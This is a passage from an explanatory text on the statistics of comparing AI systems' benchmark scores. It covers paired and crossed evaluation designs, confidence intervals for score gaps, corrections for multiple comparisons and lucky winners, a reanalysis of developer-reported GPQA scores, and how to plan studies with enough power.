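If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.41 points and a 95 percent interval of ±1.96 × 1.41, or about ±2.8 points. If the gap is smaller than 2.8 points, the interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference.

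The gap between two systems' scores has to be larger to be statistically significant when the standard errors come from only a few evaluator teams. Five teams per system give eight degrees of freedom, four from each system, so the t multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.31 instead of 1.96.

| Standard error of each score | Gap needed if the standard errors are well known | Five teams per system | Three teams per system |
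|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.8 points | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 3 points | 8.3 | 9.8 | 11.8 |

### One gap, three verdicts

Suppose the five teams that tested system A also tested system B on the same items.

| Team | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 72 | 4 |
| 2 | 71 | 73 | 2 |
| 3 | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| 4 | 74 | 76 | 2 |
| 5 | 75 | 78 | 3 |
| Mean | 72 | 75 | 3 |

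If ten different teams had produced these ten scores, an analyst could compare only the two means. System A's mean has a standard error of 1.22 points and system B's has one of 1.10, so the difference has a standard error of 1.64:

3 ± 2.31 × 1.64 = 3 ± 3.8

This interval includes zero. But the same teams tested both systems (a crossed design), so the analyst can compare the systems within each team. Team 1 reported the lowest score for both systems, and team 5 the highest. Whatever makes team 1 strict, perhaps a harsh marking guide, lowers both of its scores equally and disappears from its gap. The five gaps have a standard deviation of only 1 point, which gives a standard error of 1/√5 = 0.45:

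3 ± 2.78 × 0.45 = 3 ± 1.2

Both designs take ten tests, but the crossed design gives an interval about a third as wide. (The gaps happen to agree a little too well. If B's run noise is like A's, run noise alone should give them a standard deviation of 1.26 points. Using that figure widens the interval to ±1.6, which is safer with five teams and still excludes zero.)

For new items of the same kind, the analyst also has to allow for the choice of items. With 400 shared items, the item-sampling error is 2.24 points for A and 2.17 for B. Some of this cancels too, because items that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other. If the systems' results on individual items have a correlation of 0.5, the item-sampling error of the gap is

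√(2.24² + 2.17² − 2 × 0.5 × 2.24 × 2.17) = 2.21 points

Adding the team part gives √(2.21² + 0.45²) = 2.25, and the interval is 3 ± 4.4. (As with system A alone, the pass-or-fail formula makes this somewhat too wide. If the correlation of 0.5 applies to each item's average mark over the panel's ten runs, the interval is about ±3.7, which still includes zero.)

| Who tested the systems, and on what | Interval for the gap | Is B ahead? |
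|---|---|---|
| Separate teams for A and B, these items | 3 ± 3.8 | Not established |
| The same five teams, these items | 3 ± 1.2 | Yes |
| The same five teams, new items of the same kind | 3 ± 4.4 | Not established |

The three verdicts are consistent. The crossed design shows clearly that B did better than A on these 400 items when evaluated by teams like these. But 400 items are too few to show whether B is better at the skill behind them. The separate design can't establish even that B did better on these items, since two panels might differ by 3 points just because they have different teams.

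Comparing one team's score for A with another team's score for B is even less reliable. Of the 20 such comparisons possible from the table, four put A ahead and one is a tie.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found a similar change in conclusions with real data. They compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as an independent observation, the models separated clearly. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of the subjects someone might ask about, several models were hard to tell apart, and three could have ranked fourth. The average gaps were the same in both analyses. Treating the prompts as the sample made the ranking look firm again, so subjects mattered more than wording.

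### When a method suits one system

The crossed design removes only team effects that shift both systems' scores equally. If the same teams had reported 77, 72, 77, 73 and 76 for system B, its mean would still be 75, but the gaps between B and A would be 9, 1, 5, −1 and 1. Their standard deviation would be 4 points, and the interval for the mean gap would be 3 ± 5.0 points. The gaps may vary this much because team 1's prompt suits B especially well, while team 4's suits A.

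Adding teams reduces this kind of error, as long as they make different choices. If all five teams use one scaffold that happens to suit B, every gap is too large by about the same amount and the interval stays narrow. Adding items doesn't reduce the error, because team 1's prompt would favour B on the new items too.

Anand applied this to AI graders, which play the same role as teams here. On four sets of chat questions marked from 0 to 5, even with unlimited items, a single grader could detect only gaps of at least 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the set. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points on the same scale. Most of those papers used other tests and marking guides, so the fairest comparison is with the 17 that used MT-Bench. All 17 reported improvements below 0.54 points, the smallest gap Anand estimates a single grader can detect with MT-Bench's 80 items.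 That estimate used a generic marking guide, and MT-Bench's own guide works better.

### Comparing systems item by item

One team can get a similar benefit by comparing two systems on each item. Miller recommends this whenever the systems answered the same items, and gives two equivalent ways to calculate the standard error. The analyst can subtract one system's mark from the other's on every item and apply the ordinary formula to the differences, or use the correlation r between the two sets of marks:

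paired standard error = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

When items are scored pass or fail, only the items that one system passes and the other fails show which system is better. Suppose one team runs two systems once each on the same 400 items, and the systems get 288 and 300 right.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 255 | 33 |
| A wrong | 45 | 67 |

The systems agree on 322 items. Of the other 78, B wins 45 and A wins 33, so B leads by 12 items, or 3 points. If b is the number of items only B gets right, c the number only A gets right, and n the total,

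paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(78 − 12²/400)/400 = 2.2 points

Without pairing, the standard error would be 3.1 points. Pairing therefore reduces it here as much as doubling the number of items would, and requires only keeping the item-level results. Even with pairing, the 3-point gap is well within ±4.3.

(Miller's worked example understates the gain. He says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but by his own formula it falls from 1/6 to 1/12, which is a half.)

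*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' item scores. Readers with two published scores on the same benchmark but no item-level results can use this as a rule of thumb. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a score near 80 percent has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap between two systems should exceed about 3.5 points to be significant at the 95 percent confidence level.

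Wang also found that, after pairing, most of the remaining noise usually comes from models giving different answers to the same question on different runs. Averaging over runs then helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical gaps for two models that each solve about half the problems:

| Method | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
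| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2 to 4 |

The rule of thumb may fail for graded essays, because it comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and for several questions about one passage, because Wang did not correct for related items. It may also fail for two very different systems. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) scored language models on 80 shared items, and pairing reduced the detectable gap by 41 percent, more than the rule implies.

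### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two systems' confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them, though many readers do it. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, a gap of 2.8 points is statistically significant, but the two 95 percent intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 points. When the intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, meaning that equal systems would show a gap at least this large about 0.6 percent of the time.

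With a crossed design, the overlap can be far more misleading. System A's interval for these items runs from 68.6 to 75.4 and system B's from 72.0 to 78.0. Each interval contains the other system's mean, yet all five teams scored B higher, and the interval for the gap is 3 ± 1.2. The separate intervals include differences in how leniently the teams score, which don't affect the comparison. An evaluator who wants readers to compare systems should therefore publish an interval for the difference.

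Error bars that show one standard error instead of a 95 percent interval mislead in the other direction, because they just touch when the p-value is about 0.16, so a visible gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference. Arawjo finds in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI developers who plot error bars mostly use one standard error, and that many don't say what their bars mean. Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, labels its margins only as a "range". Anthropic described some recent bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals. If the resampling was only within problems, the bars would also leave out the item-sampling error. METR's time horizons were the only example Arawjo had come across with labelled 95 percent intervals.

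When a report doesn't define its "±", readers may be unable to tell whether a difference between two scores is statistically significant. Suppose two independent scores are 4 points apart and each is reported as "±2". If the 2 is the half-width of a 95 percent interval, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level, because it only has to exceed 2.8 points. If the 2 is a standard error, the threshold rises to 5.5 points and the difference is not significant. The institutes in the 2024 joint pilot also left their "±" undefined.

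Many papers don't report uncertainty at all. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In Anand's audit of papers from 2024 to 2026, 46 to 67 percent reported some kind of uncertainty. The two results don't show a trend, because Anand looked at papers that use AI graders and counted any standard deviation or interval. Fewer than a quarter of the papers he audited reported whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

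### "Not distinguishable" and "equal"

For new items, the gap of 3 ± 4.4 points includes zero, but it is also compatible with B being 7 points better than A, or 1 point worse. Reporting that "the systems perform equally" would leave out most of that information.

Small tests can easily miss a difference of a few points. If two systems disagree on 20 percent of 200 items, the gap between their scores must be at least 8.9 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A researcher who finds no significant difference has therefore learned little about whether there is a gap of 3 or 4 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns of this problem in comparisons with 200 items.

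Showing that two systems are practically equal takes a different test. The analyst chooses a margin in advance, say 2 points, and must rule out a larger difference in either direction. To do that, the 90 percent interval for the gap must lie entirely between −2 and +2. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. If the test had too few items to support a claim, the paper labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion" rather than false.

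Confirming that two systems score within 2 points of each other can take many items. If the systems are truly equal and disagree on 5 percent of the items, an 80 percent chance of confirming this requires about 1,070 items. If they disagree on 20 percent, it requires about 4,300. This also matters for safety, where a developer may want to claim that a new version is no more dangerous than the old one. A small test that finds "no significant increase" is weak support for that claim.

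### False winners and uncertain ranks

A leaderboard with 20 systems contains 190 pairs. If all 20 systems were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would still produce nine or ten significant differences on average. The first and last systems would also typically differ by about 7.5 points if each score had an independent standard error of 2 points.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, until one fails. With 190 pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.00026. If two scores each have a standard error of 1 point, this raises the gap needed from 2.8 points to 5.2. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a leaderboard of 37 models has 666 pairs, and the correction raises the smallest detectable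 effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Someone who picked a single pair before seeing any results doesn't need the correction.

Neuhof and Benjamini use the corrected comparisons to give each system a range of ranks. Among 20 systems, one with four significantly better systems and six significantly worse ones could rank anywhere from fifth to 14th. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes a similar approach and calls an ordering resolved only if the interval for the difference excludes zero. Arena's published rank ranges depend on whether the systems' separate intervals overlap. This test is stricter for any one pair but does not explicitly correct for the number of pairs.

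Some tests can hardly rank their top systems. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 items in its main test set, and its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6 percent of them. *PolyRoute* calculates, using a stricter 1 percent significance level, that the smallest gap the test can reliably detect between such systems is 3.6 points. Two systems that disagree on 3.6 percent of the items can't differ in score by more than 3.6 points, and the largest gap among the five is 2.8 points.

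The winner's score is also likely to be too high, for the same reason that the best score on a panel is. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate by how much. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of a benchmark's tasks, rank all the systems on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on the full set. They then rescale this excess to the full number of tasks and subtract it from the published top score.

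Xu and colleagues' snapshot of SWE-bench Verified from February 2026 had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2 percent. They estimate that these scores are 0.9 points too high. The tied leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the draws, and the third-placed system in 26.4 percent. The data don't determine the order within a leading group, which has 13 systems if the ranges of ranks cover 80 percent of the draws and 24 if they cover 95 percent.

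During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points due to luck, so a new record was often weak evidence that the new system was better than the previous leader. Many small increases can still add up to a large and well-established gain over the year.

Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were on tests with only 50 tasks. The correction seems to work reasonably well. When Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, it cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. But it accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, so random variation between runs and systems that saw the answers in training need separate checks.

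### Do developers overstate their scores?

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with scores from its own reruns. It chose one model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
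| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch found that no gap was larger than its standard error and that the smallest p-value was 0.32, so it concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

The test leaves out the error in the developer's score, but including it would make every gap even less significant, so the omission doesn't weaken Epoch's conclusion. The bigger problem is that Epoch's standard errors are too large for this comparison. They are about the size expected from a sample of 198 questions, but both sides used the same questions, so that error mostly cancels, leaving run noise and differences in method. If run noise were 1 point on each side, a gap of 2.8 points would be significant, and Llama 4 Maverick's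 gap is that large. The table gives no standard errors or numbers of runs for the developers' scores, so nobody can tell whether 1 point is realistic.

Testing the models one at a time is also a weak way to detect a tendency they share. The eight gaps average 0.7 points, with a t interval of ±1.4. Mistral had not published a score for its model, and Epoch used a third party's result that the company endorsed. Without that model, the other seven gaps average 1.1 ± 0.9 points, which excludes zero. There is a good argument for dropping it, but doing so after seeing the data calls for caution, as does Epoch's selection of only one high-scoring model per developer. Still, the table fits a small tendency for developers to report scores about a point higher than Epoch's at least as well as it fits no tendency. A better prompt could easily add a point, so a gap of that size isn't evidence of dishonesty,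 and the table shows no sign of overstatement by 5 or 10 points.

### Planning a study to detect 3 points

If the true gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap falls short of significance half the time. Planners usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap, which requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a 3-point gap with that probability requires the difference to have a standard error of no more than 3/2.8 = 1.07 points.

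For a crossed design with shared items, the variance of the gap is roughly

items/n + methods/K + runs/(n × K × R)

where n is the number of items, K the number of teams and R the number of runs per team. "Items" is the variance, from item to item, in how much better one system does than the other. "Methods" is the variance, from team to team, in how much a team's method favours one system, and "runs" is the run-to-run variance in a pair of marks. For systems A and B, the item part is about 1,300 and the run part about 1,280, in squared points, if B's run noise is like A's. The five gaps are too few for a good estimate of the method part, so the table assumes that teams' methods shift the gap by a standard deviation of 2 points.

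| Items | Teams | Runs per team | Answers per system | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 2 | 4,000 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 5 | 10 | 20,000 | 5.7 |
| 400 | 25 | 2 | 20,000 | 5.2 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 5.7 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 2 | 20,000 | 3.4 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 1 | 20,000 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 20,000 | 3.0 |

The top row is the panel that tested systems A and B. With five times as many answers, it could either barely improve or detect the 3-point gap, depending on where the answers go. No number of teams or runs can get the detectable gap below about 5 points with 400 items, and no number of items can get it below 5.6 with a single team. (The small panels would do slightly worse than the table shows, because they need a t multiplier for the method part.)

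It is sensible to put extra effort into reducing the largest source of variance. A benchmark with a few dozen tasks usually needs more tasks. Multiple-choice tests with a fixed prompt and answer key leave little room for differences in method, so one careful team may be enough. Agent tests often need more teams, because each team chooses its own scaffold and that choice may suit one system better. More runs help most when the question is about performance on a fixed set of items that is hard to expand.

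Running each item several times also helps when the system's answers are erratic and only one team is available. In Miller's example with 198 items, ten runs instead of one reduce the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a separate example, in which he calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point gap. That calculation assumes no run noise and includes the slip about correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the number is about 730 without run noise, and about 3,600 with a single run and as much run noise as in the 198-item example.

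Planners can use a small pilot to estimate how much each source of noise contributes to the variance. Messing recommends varying the prompts and graders that will differ in real use, then projecting how precise various designs would be. The projection depends on which prompts and graders were in the pilot, so he uses it to diagnose where the noise comes from rather than as a mechanical rule.

### Gaps that matter in use

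A large enough study can detect a gap too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every MMLU answer as independent, even models with very similar scores differed statistically significantly. They suggest choosing an indifference margin, such as 2 points, and testing whether the gap exceeds that margin rather than zero.

The margin depends on the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises setting a study's target difference to the smallest one that would change the decision, not the one researchers hope to report. Suppose a company uses system A and would switch to B only for a gain of at least 5 points, because switching is expensive. If the 400 items are exactly the tasks it needs done, the crossed interval of 1.8 to 4.2 points shows that B is better, but not by enough to justify switching. A company with no switching costs might choose B on the same evidence.

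The same 3-point gain can also matter more near the top of the scale. A system that goes from 50 to 53 percent makes 6 percent fewer errors, while one that goes from 96 to 99 percent makes 75 percent fewer, which could mean that a person no longer has to check every answer. On a test of whether a system can help with a cyberattack, a 3-point gain from easy items may matter less than a single success on a task no earlier system could do.
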